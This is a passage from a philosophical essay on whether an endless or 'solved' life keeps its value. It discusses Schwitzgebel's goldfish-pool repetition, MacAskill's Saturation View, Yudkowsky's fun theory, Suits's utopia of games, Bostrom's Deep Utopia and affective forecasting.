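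Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, defends Williams without contesting the objection that we may never run out of things to live for. On his reading, Williams needs only two weaker claims, that it is not unthinkable that we will run out and that if we do, we will have died too late. This fits Williams's demand for something that makes boredom "unthinkable", which none of the proposed pursuits comes close to meeting. But it is also not unthinkable that a mortal will outlive her reasons for living by the age of sixty, and few people would take that as a reason to prefer dying at fifty. The defence also gains much of its force from cases where the immortal cannot choose to die, whereas Elina could stop renewing her elixir. Even if she could not, someone deciding whether to become immortal would have to compare the chance of dying too late with the chance of dying too early, which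 is close to certain for people who love their lives.

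## Does repeating the best experience add value?

Suppose that nobody in an endless life is ever bored, because every repetition feels new. Williams's objection that an immortal would become bored then no longer applies, and Fischer's repeatable pleasures can continue forever. This settles what the life feels like, but leaves open the evaluative question of whether the thousandth round of the same pleasures adds anything to it.

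The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this case *goldfish-pool immortality*. The name comes from a Neil Gaiman story in which a man says that carp remember only about thirty seconds, so a fish greets a companion of a hundred years as a stranger. Real goldfish have better memories, but a forgetful immortal would likewise repeat the same pleasures as if they were new. Schwitzgebel also mentions a real case, in which an acquaintance's mother with severe amnesia kept begging to go to Las Vegas because she never got to go any more. Her son took her, and on the day they came home she was begging to go again. Would a second trip have been worth as much as the first?

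### Why a finite mind must repeat itself

A mind with *N* bits of memory has only 2<sup>N</sup> possible states, since each bit can take two values. Once an immortal's mind has been through all of them, it must return to one it has been in before. Her memories are part of that state, so whenever it recurs, she remembers only what she seemed to remember the first time, and the experience feels as fresh as it did then.

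She might still never live through every possible experience, because she could circle among a handful of states. Repetition also need not come soon. A thousand bits, far less than a brain holds, allow about 10³⁰¹ states, and going through them all at ten per second would take around 10²⁹² years. Schwitzgebel imagines a brain of a hundred trillion neurons, each with a hundred trillion distinguishable states. Even then, the number of combinations is finite, so an endless life would eventually repeat some of them.

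She could avoid repeating herself if her mind kept growing. Schwitzgebel thinks this leads to a dilemma. If she doesn't grow, she will endlessly repeat experiences she has forgotten. If she does, she will eventually run through everything a human could experience, then everything other mammals could, then everything creatures like those we can imagine could. After that, her experiences become stranger without limit. At some point it is doubtful whether she is still the person who wanted to live for ever, or whether that person has any special reason to care about her. This is Williams's identity condition applied to a much larger change.

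The dilemma is incomplete, because growth needn't bring strangeness. Each extra bit doubles the number of states, so avoiding an exact repeat for *T* moments takes only about log₂*T* bits. Suppose an immortal relives one lovely afternoon for ever, except that a counter on the wall goes up by one each time. She needs a little more memory now and then to take in the number, but no two afternoons are identical and nothing alien ever happens. Few people would say she had escaped repetition. The number of possible states limits how long a life can go without an exact repeat, but a life can be repetitive in every way that matters long before then.

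### Four ways to value a repeat

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, asks the question about the whole cosmos. Imagine a universe that begins with a Big Bang and ends with a Big Crunch, after which there is nothing. Now imagine that the same history happens exactly twice, or that it replays for ever. If a single run is worth *x*, there are four simple views about the second:

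- **Equal value:** two runs are worth *x*, so repetition adds nothing and costs nothing.
- **Linear value:** two runs are worth 2*x*, and endless runs are worth infinitely much.
- **Diminishing returns:** two runs are worth more than *x* but less than 2*x*.
- **Loss of value:** two runs are worth less than *x*, because repetition cheapens both.

The last view has some appeal. If there were a billion *Mona Lisas*, each would be worth very little, and there may be something fitting about a world with only one Confucius. But Schwitzgebel suspects that this appeal comes partly from markets, where we are used to paying more for what is scarce.

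Schwitzgebel's main argument against the first and last views concerns an imagined goldfish swimming round a ring-shaped pool. Each lap takes two minutes, and the fish sees, does and thinks exactly the same things every time, enjoying them as if they were new. If you stopped the fish and explained this, it would still want to see what was round the next bend. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be right to want this, and that you would harm it by ending its laps, however many it had already swum. He grants that the first lap may be special and that later laps may make it less rare. As long as this loss is smaller than the good of another lap, diminishing returns is the correct view. He adds that if the value of each new lap doesn't shrink towards zero, endless repetition is infinitely good.

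The argument is good evidence that another lap is worth something, at least if pleasant experience has any value, but it is weaker evidence of how much. The fish is in the same condition on every lap, so it wants to go on just as much each time. If its wish measures what the next lap is worth, all the laps are worth the same, which is the linear view. Schwitzgebel reaches diminishing returns only by allowing for something special about the first lap that the fish can't notice. The argument also compares swimming on only with stopping, while someone choosing a value target usually has to compare repeating one experience with having a different one.

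Whether repeats lose value can change which set of experiences is worth more. In an invented example, a person who never gets bored has time for twenty experiences. The best kind is worth 10 the first time, and another kind is worth 6. If each repeat is worth 0.9 times the one before, although it feels just as good, twenty of the best are worth 10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰)/(1 − 0.9), or about 88. Ten of each are worth (10 + 6) × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9), or about 104. If repeats keep their full value, twenty of the best are worth 200 and ten of each are worth 160.

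| Invented example | Twenty of the best | Ten of each | The best, repeated for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every repeat counts in full | 200 | 160 | Infinite |
| Repeats add nothing | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Each repeat is worth 0.9 of the last | 88 | 104 | 100 |

With the 0.9 discount, an eternity of the best experience is worth slightly less than ten of each. But variety is worth more only if the discount is fairly steep. If each repeat kept more than about 95% of the value of the one before, twenty of the best would be worth more than ten of each. The eternal case also depends on the value of a repeat falling towards zero quickly enough. If no repeat were worth less than 1, the total would grow without limit, as it does for Schwitzgebel. So two people who both accept diminishing returns can still disagree completely about an open-ended outcome.

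The twentieth repetition feels exactly like the first, but it counts for only 1.35, compared with 10 for the first. The person enjoys it as much as ever, so satiation doesn't explain the discount, and anyone who accepts the discount has to say what has been lost.

### The single best moment, replayed

On the linear view nothing has been lost. Suppose an experience of kind *k* has value *v*<sub>k</sub> and uses up *c*<sub>k</sub> of some resource. With *B* units of the resource, the most value anyone can produce is *B* times the largest ratio *v*<sub>k</sub>/*c*<sub>k</sub>, which requires using all of it on experiences with that ratio. Unless two kinds tie for the largest ratio, any other use produces less value, so the best future is one optimal experience repeated as often as the resource allows.

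The philosopher Will MacAskill calls this the Monoculture Problem in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that came out of his work with Christian Tarsney. He thinks it may one day matter in practice. If digital minds are possible, a future civilisation could search for the mind that gets the most welfare out of its resources and then copy it endlessly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, had already argued that a mind without our taste for novelty would build a future like this. In a follow-up to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill quotes Yudkowsky's "Value is Fragile", which describes a mind that has almost all of human morality except boredom and spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again".

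Yudkowsky argues in "In Praise of Boredom" (2009) that any efficient agent has to divide its effort between looking for better options and using the best one it has found. Searching is valuable at first because the agent can use any improvement for a long time. As the easy improvements run out, searching becomes less useful, and the agent switches to repeating what works. It has no reason to stop repeating, since it searched only to find something better to repeat. Humans differ because evolution gave us a liking for exploration that we now value for its own sake.

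This liking is selective. We don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, and changing the shade of a video game's pixels doesn't make it a new game, an example that MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* repeats. As a rough test, Yudkowsky suggests that an activity is novel if it can teach you an insight you don't already have. The counter on the wall fails this test because it teaches the immortal nothing. But every round of the goldfish pool passes, because the forgetful immortal has lost whatever she learned on the previous round and can learn it again. To rule her life out, Yudkowsky would have to count everything she has *ever* known, including what she has forgotten.

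The argument is persuasive as a forecast about agents with simple, additive goals. It is much weaker as an argument that variety is valuable, because it relies on readers already finding the replayed future terrible. A mind without a taste for novelty would find our varied future wasteful. One reader also doubted that this taste was as widespread as Yudkowsky supposed, since many people seem happy to keep winning money and status in the same way for years. Yudkowsky replied that their lives only look repetitive from a distance, because they eat different meals and watch different films. That is probably true, but variety in meals may show only that people get tired of the same meal.

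### The Saturation View

MacAskill tries to show that variety has value of its own. He compares two worlds with the same number of people. In *Variety*, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In *Homogeneity*, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He expects most people to prefer Variety, but two principles found in nearly all theories of population ethics imply the opposite. Under Pareto, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off makes the world better. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. If everyone in Variety rose to the level of the best-off person while their lives stayed as different as before, the new world would be better than Variety by Pareto and exactly as good as Homogeneity by Anonymity. Homogeneity would therefore be better than Variety,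 and anyone who disagrees must reject or restrict one of the principles. MacAskill restricts both to cases where the kinds of life stay the same.

He knows that the preference for Variety might be a mistake. Variety helps us learn and discover, and it is a sensible hedge for people who don't know what is valuable, so we may be treating a useful thing as good in itself. In reply, he asks us to imagine that a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything anyone has felt never happens, because the whole world is filled with repetitions of a slightly better moment. He thinks this would be a tremendous loss. He also points out that the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth, and that Michelangelo's *David* matters more than its replicas. But neither example closely resembles a repeated experience that feels new to the person having it. The thousandth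 explorer knows that others got there first, and their efforts made the journey easier.

The Saturation View itself starts with a space of *types*, which are qualitative kinds of experience such as awe or the taste of a peach. (The theory could also use whole lives, but MacAskill prefers experiences.) A distance *d* says how similar two types are, and a measure *μ* says how large each region of the space is. Each experience has a type *t* and a welfare level *u*, and it contributes "intensity" to its own type and, more weakly, to similar ones. At any point *s* in the space, the total intensity from good experiences is

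*I*⁺(*s*) = Σ *f*(*u*<sub>i</sub>) × *κ*(*d*(*t*<sub>i</sub>, *s*) / *R*(*u*<sub>i</sub>))

The sum runs over all the experiences with positive welfare. The function *f* converts welfare into intensity, and by default it leaves welfare as it is. *R* is how far an experience reaches, and *κ* falls from 1 at the experience's own type to 0 at the edge of its reach. Bad experiences produce a separate intensity, *I*⁻, in the same way. The value of a world *w* is then

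*V*(*w*) = ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁺(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁻(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*)

Here *φ* is the saturation function. It rises from 0 towards 1 and flattens out as intensity grows, so extra experiences of a type add less and less once there are many like them. *C*(*s*) is the most value point *s* can contribute, and the total of these caps is finite. MacAskill compares the space to a colour wheel lit by many tiny lamps. A world is better the more of the wheel it lights up, and each spot has a maximum brightness.

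He adds two conditions. Under *limited reach*, no single type can light up nearly the whole wheel, however many copies exist. Under *low-welfare confinement*, barely good experiences can never, in any number or arrangement, produce as much value as better ones can. The second condition is meant to block Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than any population of wonderful lives.

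MacAskill's toy version has nine cells, and a cell with intensity *x* is worth *φ*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), which is always below 1. An intensity of 3 is worth 0.75 in one cell but 1.5 if split equally among three. A world with only one type of experience can have positive intensity in at most six cells, so its value never reaches 6, while the value of a varied world can get arbitrarily close to 9.

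The invented example above has the same general shape, but it discounts repeats much more steeply than MacAskill wants to. In his preferred version, *φ* is almost a straight line until there are perhaps trillions of trillions of trillions of near-duplicates, so an exact copy of a blissful experience adds nearly as much value as the original. With only twenty experiences to distribute and few others like them in existence, he would rank twenty of the best above ten of each, which is also the result of simple addition. The Saturation View is about vast futures, and it gives a person planning a long life hardly any reason to vary her pleasures for the world's sake.

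The Saturation View also differs from the view that two identical experiences count as one. On that view, a copy adds nothing, but the same bliss with a slightly different shade in the background adds its full value again, so the best future would consist of almost identical lives with trivial differences. On the Saturation View, a trivially different experience adds barely more value than an exact copy.

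### Objections to counting variety

Elliott Thornley objected that to get from Homogeneity to Variety you have to make someone's life worse without making anyone's life better. In the follow-up, MacAskill replies that Variety is better as a pattern, not better *for* anyone, and that people who think wild nature or great art has value apart from human welfare already accept something similar. This shows that his view resembles other respectable views, but it won't persuade a hedonist who rejects all such values. MacAskill also concedes Thornley's point that the people in the better world may each be worse off.

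A related complaint is that the preference for Variety counts boredom twice. A commenter on the post that introduced *The Saturation View* argues that the stated welfare levels already include any harm that sameness does to the people in Homogeneity. If we still feel that their world is worse, we are probably imagining ourselves getting bored in it, despite instructions to take the welfare levels as given. This seems plausible, because nobody has ever had an experience that stayed equally good through a billion repetitions, so our reactions come from experiences that got worse as they were repeated.

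Another commenter raised a problem for people who aren't hedonists. An exact copy of the best-off person in Variety would have that person's memories and affections, but most of the friends she remembers don't exist in Homogeneity. She would be living in something like Nozick's experience machine. On a desire theory or an objective-list theory, she would be worse off than the original, so we could explain what is wrong with her world without giving variety any special value. The problem is smaller if we copy single experiences rather than whole lives, but then some of the horror at a world of identical people no longer applies.

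Many critics dislike that the view makes the value of one experience depend on others far away. On this view, if enough people on distant planets have already had lives like yours, your deep and happy life adds almost nothing to the world, and you could never find out. MacAskill answers that distant lives affect the value of ours only when they are very similar to ours and extremely numerous. He thinks that if perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would be natural to prefer creating something new.

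But these similar lives may actually exist. Schwitzgebel argues that the universe is plausibly infinite and contains infinitely many near-duplicates of everyone in it. He welcomes this, since he thinks every duplicate adds some value. On the Saturation View, the same universe would already have lit every part of the wheel that it could, and nothing anyone did would make it better. Forethought admits that we may well live in such a universe. MacAskill leans towards a version that uses infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction, so that one more happy life can at least break a tie. Good deeds would then still improve the world, but only by an infinitely small amount.

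Suffering poses the biggest problem for MacAskill's view. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, another torture adds very little badness to a world that already contains enough like it. Adding a huge amount of familiar suffering along with one new, barely pleasant life could even be better than doing nothing. MacAskill calls this "cheap suffering" and considers it part of the strongest case against his view. He could let suffering add up without limit, but then a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh the near-certainty of a blissful future. He also suggests treating all suffering as a single type, so that varied tortures are no worse than uniform ones. This answers readers who saw no reason why variety should make torture worse, but suffering would still saturate. *The Reified Referent* raises a concern about good experiences too, that valuing variety could push a world towards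 a wider range of highs and lows and away from tranquillity.

The map of types also depends on someone deciding which differences between experiences count. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that MacAskill has fitted the map to the moral intuitions that he and his collaborators share. He acknowledges this and allows that the distances and sizes on the map may be only mathematical devices for producing plausible verdicts. The clearest case is low-welfare confinement, since it seems just as possible that barely pleasant experiences come in more varieties than wonderful ones do. MacAskill replies that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, don't come in a barely pleasant form, whereas he can't think of many that come only in that form. This gives low-welfare confinement some support, but nobody has drawn the map that an agent would rely on if they adopted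 the Saturation View as a value target.

### From one life to a whole population

MacAskill's main appeal to people who don't share his preference for Variety is to ask them to imagine living for an extraordinarily long time. They can either have a wide range of wonderful experiences or find the single best moment and relive it again and again without ever being bored. He expects most people to choose the range. According to an old argument for utilitarianism, which he traces to C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, to judge a world impartially you should imagine living every life in it, one after another. On that view, if you would want variety in your own life, you should also want it across everyone's.

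The same comparison gives MacAskill a second answer to Thornley. Someone who chooses a varied life makes some of her moments less good than they could have been. During the second-best experience, she might complain that she could have had the best one, but she would be overlooking that her life as a whole is richer. MacAskill suggests that we might think of all lives in the same way, as parts of one life.

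One critic replied that people judge their lives by how the parts fit together, not by adding up the good moments, and that a population has no such shape. There are also ordinary reasons for wanting variety within a life. We remember earlier experiences, learn from them and carry them into later ones, whereas strangers on different planets don't build on each other's experiences. For example, someone who raised a child and then learned the cello is a different cellist from someone who has only ever played.

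The forgetful immortal is a useful test because she is one person, yet her rounds are nearly as separate as the lives of strangers. Suppose she can either repeat the best round or have a different, slightly worse round each time, and she will remember nothing either way. If variety is good because of what people remember and build on, she has no reason to choose the varied rounds. The preference for variety within a life then gives no support to variety across a population, where memory doesn't connect the parts either. If the varied rounds are still better for her, variety matters even when nobody notices it, and it is much easier to argue for variety across a population. But then Thornley's objection applies within a single life, because each round would be a little worse for her and she would never be aware of anything that made up for it.

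People seem to disagree about this case. One of MacAskill's readers imagined choosing between something amazing and something slightly less amazing, with no memory of having had either, and said he would take the amazing one every time. Anyone who agrees with him has little reason to object to replaying the best moment forever. But if someone would still choose the varied rounds, they have found a value that nobody could confirm or refute by reporting how the life feels.

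## Would life keep its point if nothing needed doing?

A life can be varied and absorbing and still seem pointless. A nurse might love her work for thirty years, learn something from it every week, and then discover that all her patients would have recovered just as quickly without her. She would have no reason to expect the work to bore her, but she might well ask what she was doing it for. In a society that had solved all its problems, everyone would be in her position.

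The philosopher Bernard Suits worked through this worry in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic dialogue based on Aesop's fable. In the fable, the grasshopper plays all summer and has nothing to eat in winter, while the ants work and survive. Suits sides with the grasshopper, who tells his disciples as he dies that the ideal life is spent playing games.

### Why Suits thought only games would be left

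Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer aims to get a ball into a hole, a result he could describe without mentioning golf. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of doing this, such as carrying the ball down the fairway by hand. The golfer accepts the rules because without them there would be no golf. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, because he would gladly use the machine.

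Suits then imagines a utopia in which computers read people's thoughts and supply whatever they want at once. Yorke (2018), in *Bernard Suits on Capacities*, compares this to an endless supply of magic lamps, each granting endless wishes. Suits rules out most of what people might do there. Nobody can do good deeds, because there is no evil to put right. Nobody makes art, because Suits thinks art feeds on emotions that come from conflict and lack, and nobody does research, because anyone can have any answer they want. People still need something to strive for, and games supply it, because their obstacles exist only so that someone can try to overcome them.

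In Suits's utopia, John Striver gets tired of having nothing to do and builds a house by carpentry, although he could have wished for one. William Seeker solves a scientific problem himself instead of asking the computers. Both choose a needlessly hard method because they want the activity, so both are playing games. Suits concludes that any trade that survived in utopia would be a sport.

This argument proves less than Suits claims. People who needed nothing could still listen to music or enjoy a friend's company, and neither is a game on his definition. The philosopher Thomas Hurka (2019), in the *New Statesman*, lists pleasure, understanding and love among the human goods besides achievement, and none of these obviously requires an unsolved problem. Suits does show that *striving* in utopia would mostly take the form of games, which is enough to raise the nurse's question.

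He raises it himself at the end of the book. Skepticus, one of the disciples, suspects that Striver and Seeker would find their make-believe carpentry and science futile. The grasshopper then has a vision in which they do. Most people, he thinks, cannot find life worth living unless they believe they are doing something useful, and the people of utopia realise that they aren't. Research Outreach (2020), in a profile of the Suits scholar Deborah Vossen, describes the two possible endings as delusion, in which people convince themselves that their labour is vital to human survival, and oblivion, in which they accept the truth and vanish "as though they had never been". The vision echoes an earlier dream in the book, which The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes. In the dream, everyone alive, including carpenters, philosophers, lovers and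 thieves, is playing a game without knowing it. Whenever the grasshopper convinces someone of this, that person ceases to exist.

Carpentry absorbed Striver until he realized that nobody needed the house, so his trouble isn't boredom. His belief is true, and the only question is whether it gives him a good reason to despair. Another passage in Suits suggests that it doesn't. A prudent person sacrifices something good, such as leisure, only when she must to get something better, and she would like to do this as little as possible. If she succeeded completely, no prudent work would be left, and it would be odd for her to complain about that, since she had been trying to make the work unnecessary.

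The view that only usefulness has value also leads to a regress. Suppose the carpenter's work matters only because someone needs the house, and that person's life matters only because someone else needs *her* work, and so on. We never reach anything that makes the whole chain worthwhile. Some things must therefore be worth having even though they are useful for nothing else. This rules out the view, but being useful to others could still be one good among several, and utopia would lack it.

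Everyday life provides some evidence against the grasshopper's vision. Golfers know that nobody needs the ball to be in the hole, but they don't despair. The University of Louisville's *Discovering the Meaning of Life* describes the work of the philosopher Avery Kolers, who points out that games are arbitrary, in that they have value only because we decide to play, yet matter a lot to us while we are playing. But most golfers also have people who rely on them, so their contentment is weak evidence about a life with nothing in it but golf.

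Lopez Frias and Gimeno Monfort, in *Utopia and the meaning of life*, read Suits's utopia as a device for arguing that people should look for challenges in the lives they have now, so it may also be a mistake to treat it as a forecast.

### Is difficulty worth anything by itself?

Hurka thinks Striver's carpentry would be worth something even if nobody needed the house. In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, he rejects Suits's claim that playing games is the supreme good, but he argues that playing good games has real value because they are difficult, and difficulty is a large part of what makes something an achievement. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement for most people, though it may be for someone with a disability. Hurka also appeals to Nozick's experience machine. People in the machine think they are climbing Everest, but they achieve no goal in the real world.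 If that is part of what is wrong with life in the machine, then really climbing Everest has some value, even though reaching the top isn't useful.

He offers a simple model of this value. Each goal that someone achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth 7. The seven could instead form a hierarchy, in which two goals are means to each of two larger ones, and those two are means to a final goal. The four at the bottom are then worth 1 each, the two in the middle 3 each, and the final goal 7, for a total of 17. If bad luck prevents her from reaching the final goal, she loses its 7 units. The total doesn't depend on what the final goal is, so on this model winning a chess tournament can score as highly as founding a hospital.

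Playing a game for its own sake adds a second value. Hurka holds that if something is good, loving it for what makes it good is also good. An amateur golfer who accepts the rules partly because they make the game hard loves difficulty, and so has both goods.

But Hurka concedes that games lack one kind of value. If two activities are equally difficult and only one produces something good, that one is better *in itself*, as well as for its results. He admires Tiger Woods less than Nelson Mandela. People in Suits's utopia could go through the complicated procedures of farming or medicine, but they would not be feeding or curing anyone who would otherwise go without. Because their world is already perfect, they can't have the good of producing good things that would not otherwise exist. Hurka thinks such a world might still be better on balance than any world where people's work is needed. The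 nurse's thirty years of skilled work were an achievement, and she is also right to feel that the work lacked something.

In his reply to Hurka, the philosopher John Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* explains that, on Tasioulas's view, achievement in a game is worth something only because playing the game is already good. The paper objects that both his account and Hurka's are too narrow. Their disagreement affects what a utopia would have to preserve. People there would need things that are hard to do if Hurka is right, but if Tasioulas is right, they would mainly need to stay playful, as small children do without achieving much.

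Difficulty would also be harder to preserve. Yorke notes that the inhabitants could wish for different bodies, so a runner who found the hundred metres too hard could become faster. To keep the race hard, she would have to refuse a faster body as well as obey the rules. This makes the obstacle more artificial, but perhaps not pointless, since mountaineers don't seem to feel that the existence of helicopters spoils the climb.

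Suits hoped that utopia would have much better games than ours. In Yorke's interpretation, games bring out abilities that nothing else requires. He compares a person's abilities to a hundred switches and says that someone with eighty switched on is much closer to the ideal than someone with thirty. A new sport in which players control their moves by flexing their back muscles might turn on a switch that hardly anybody uses. But Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) sets out another of Yorke's arguments, that Suits's utopia is unintelligible because we have no clear sense of what its games would involve. That conclusion goes too far, since someone who had only seen draughts could understand the hope for a better board game. Still, the argument is a fair reply to anyone who offers these unknown games as a reason for confidence.

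Vossen proposes that the goal of life is "being-in-the-zone", and that the best games would bring everyone into that state. This would prevent boredom, but Striver may well have been in the zone while he was sawing, and that didn't help him once he stopped to think.

### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" that comes about because superintelligent machines turn out well. No practical task requires human effort, and people can redesign human nature as they like. In his review of the book, Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two ways people might become redundant. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the jobs. Bostrom considers this relatively superficial because people could develop a culture of leisure built around art, sport, nature and conversation, and he gives historical examples of groups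 that have.

In *deep redundancy*, even efforts at self-improvement lose their purpose. Tiny robots keep your body fit while you sleep, so you don't need to exercise. Machines can edit knowledge directly into your brain, so you don't need to study. A retired person who wants to speak Italian today has to study it, but in Bostrom's world she could speak it within hours.

Pleasure and rich experience would both survive deep redundancy. There could be far more pleasure than anyone has now, and people with enhanced minds could be moved by beauty we cannot perceive. People could also keep active, since machines could set them demanding tasks that made full use of their new abilities. Bostrom calls this *artificial purpose*.

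Whether life would stay interesting is more complicated, because Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from living an objectively boring life. People who could redesign their minds could get rid of the feeling. But a life is objectively boring if what it contains doesn't merit interest, even if the person living it is fascinated. This is a specific case of the difference between felt and actual emptiness, so Williams's objection to a drug against boredom applies here too.

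Purpose is the value under most threat. Hammerton reports that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which people couldn't do if all their efforts were redundant. Bostrom grants this, but asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good things around us, which utopia would give us more opportunity to do. He also develops a theory of meaning that doesn't require anyone to produce anything.

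Hammerton makes two main criticisms of Bostrom. Bostrom suggests that utopia's pleasures might make up for a lack of meaning, but doesn't explain how to weigh one kind of value against another. He also shows that at least one plausible theory of meaning allows for meaningful lives in utopia, but doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. The first criticism is more serious. Whether someone welcomes the solved world depends on whether they think enough pleasure can make up for any loss of purpose, and nothing in Bostrom's description of utopia can settle whether they are right.

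Human effort may also be less replaceable than Bostrom and Suits suppose. A girl may want her father to read her a story. A machine could read it better, but she wants *him* to take the trouble. Nothing else can satisfy this wish, unless someone deceives her or alters her to remove it. Friendships and marriages are full of such wishes, and as long as people have them, some things will need doing that only one particular person can do. The solved world would lack these tasks only if its inhabitants had also stopped wanting things from one another, and that would result from a choice to redesign people rather than from having abundant machines.

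### Challenges that teach something new

Yudkowsky calls his account of what would make a future worth living *fun theory*. The overview *Fun Theory* argues that people commonly go wrong by proposing to maximise a single human value, such as pleasure. A good life needs many things, including love, company, beauty, learning and challenge, and a future missing almost any one of them would probably be very unpleasant. People might decide on reflection to drop some of their values, such as bloodlust, but should keep the rest. On this view, Bostrom's abundant pleasure would do little to make up for a lack of challenge.

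Yudkowsky's test of novelty is whether an activity teaches you something. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), he applies it to challenges such as the Rubik's Cube. Someone who solves one without help must discover some deep ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the others alone. A second cube is less fun because she already knows most of what it could teach her. Even a four-dimensional cube would probably teach her nothing as fundamental. Learning is enjoyable, but it leaves less to learn, and cleverer people run out sooner.

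Yudkowsky thinks the supply of worthwhile problems also grows. These problems lie between the trivial and the impossible. As a person learns, some problems become too easy for her, but others that were once impossible come within reach. If her mind grows as well, she can understand problems that she could not have represented before. The number of problems that a mind of size *N* can represent grows roughly as 2<sup>*N*</sup>. Yudkowsky says that even if the number of enjoyable ones grew only as *N*², there would still be more than anyone could bear to work through before moving on to a larger mind. But the *N*² rate is only a supposition, and whether it would be enough depends on how quickly people get through the problems.

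Yudkowsky uses the *busy beaver* numbers to suggest that deep insights might never run out. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer, and BB(*N*) is the largest number of steps that any machine with at most *N* states can run on a blank tape before it halts. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No single program can calculate BB(*N*) for every *N*. If one could, we could find out whether any such machine ever halts by running it for BB(*N*) steps and checking whether it had stopped, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question in general. So whatever fixed method we use, there is always more to discover about slightly larger machines. He calls this suggestive but inconclusive, and admits that an eternity of studying Turing machines may not sound exciting.

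These arguments mostly concern boredom. One reader of *Complex Novelty* replied that once people can copy insights straight into one another's brains, learning that way will take no effort, and choosing to learn slowly instead will bring no real victory. The reader also couldn't see why the thousandth irrelevant maths problem would be any better than the thousandth table leg. Fun theory has a partial answer, which is that understanding may be worth having for its own sake. Hurka thinks it is, and he applies the same model to knowledge as to achievement, so a principle that explains many facts is worth more than the same facts learned separately. But this answer won't much comfort someone who wants to be needed.

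### Peer and his table legs

The table legs come from *Permutation City*, a science-fiction novel by Greg Egan. One character, Peer, lives as software and has an "exoself", a program that gives him new passions at random intervals, each of which enthralls him while it lasts. In the passage Yudkowsky quotes, Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he contributed important new results to group theory, a branch of mathematics, and earlier still he wrote over three hundred comic operas and studied the human brain for sixty-seven years.

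Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. Peer learns nothing from the latest table leg that he hadn't learned from the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky thinks he might as well have modified himself to enjoy noughts and crosses. He also thinks the passage implies that Peer has run out of better things to do. One of his readers disagreed, and the text supports that reader. The exoself chooses Peer's pursuits at random, so table legs may have followed group theory by chance, and something harder may come next. Peer's life as a whole is more varied than most people's.

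Peer's hobbies show the difference between two complaints about an activity, that it teaches nothing and that nobody needs it. Making table legs teaches him nothing, and the legs are useless because they sit in a warehouse and nobody makes them into tables. His group theory taught him a great deal but was just as useless, because no other mathematician in his world would ever hear of it. A nurse changing her thousandth dressing is the opposite case, since she learns nothing but her patient needs it. The table legs fail Yudkowsky's test, while the group theory passes. If Suits's grasshopper is right about most people, they would find both hobbies futile once they noticed that nobody needed the results.

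Peer doesn't find either of them futile, so his exoself solves the problem of felt emptiness. He avoids Striver's despair without deluding himself that he is useful, and he knows he will probably abandon the workshop before he reaches his target. Hedonists and Wolf will disagree about him much as they do about the contented Sisyphus, though Peer seems neither deceived about what he is doing nor too dull to understand it.

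Without adjustment, Hurka's model implies that if each leg counts as a means to the total, reaching 200,000 would be worth 400,001 units, one for each leg and 200,001 for the final goal. That would make it one of the greatest achievements in history. Hurka avoids this by suggesting that we might deny significant value to achievements whose parts are all of the same repetitive type. The suggestion is sensible, but it means we have to build judgements about which activities are worthwhile into the model before it can give an acceptable result for Peer.

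Peer's enthusiasm is suspect because he would be equally enthralled by *anything* the exoself picked. Its being engineered isn't enough to discredit it, since nobody chooses their first passions, and a person who loves model railways because her father did may have a perfectly good hobby. But suppose Peer is certain to report deep satisfaction whether or not carving is worthwhile. By Bayes' theorem, we should multiply our prior odds that carving is worthwhile by the ratio of the probabilities of his report in the two cases. That ratio is 1, so his report should leave our opinion unchanged. His life may be good, but his contentment is evidence of that only to the extent that contentment itself makes a life good.

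So Peer illustrates the problem for anyone who thinks a good life requires more than satisfaction, but other uses of the same technology might not. If a drug had lifted Mill's depression in 1826, he could have enjoyed music again, and the music would have been as good as before. The drug would have restored his ability to respond to something valuable, whereas the exoself makes Peer respond the same way whether or not there is anything valuable to respond to. One way to tell which change someone has undergone is to see whether a dull play can still bore her.

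## How well do people predict what they will enjoy?

Peer never has to predict what he will enjoy, because his exoself makes him enjoy whatever comes next. Everyone else has to guess, and much of the argument about endless lives depends on guesses. Williams expected an endless life to become unbearable, while Fischer expected good food and music to go on pleasing us. Nobody can test either guess over an eternity, but psychologists have tested thousands of smaller ones by asking people how something will make them feel and asking again once it has happened.

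### How much a single event matters

An *affective forecast* is a prediction about one's own emotional reaction to a future event. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reports that these forecasts often show an *impact bias*, in which people expect stronger and longer-lasting reactions than they actually have. Wilson, Gilbert and their colleagues found this bias for break-ups, tenure decisions, elections and football matches. In the usual study, people imagine that the event has happened and predict how happy they will be in general some time afterwards. Researchers later ask them how happy they are.

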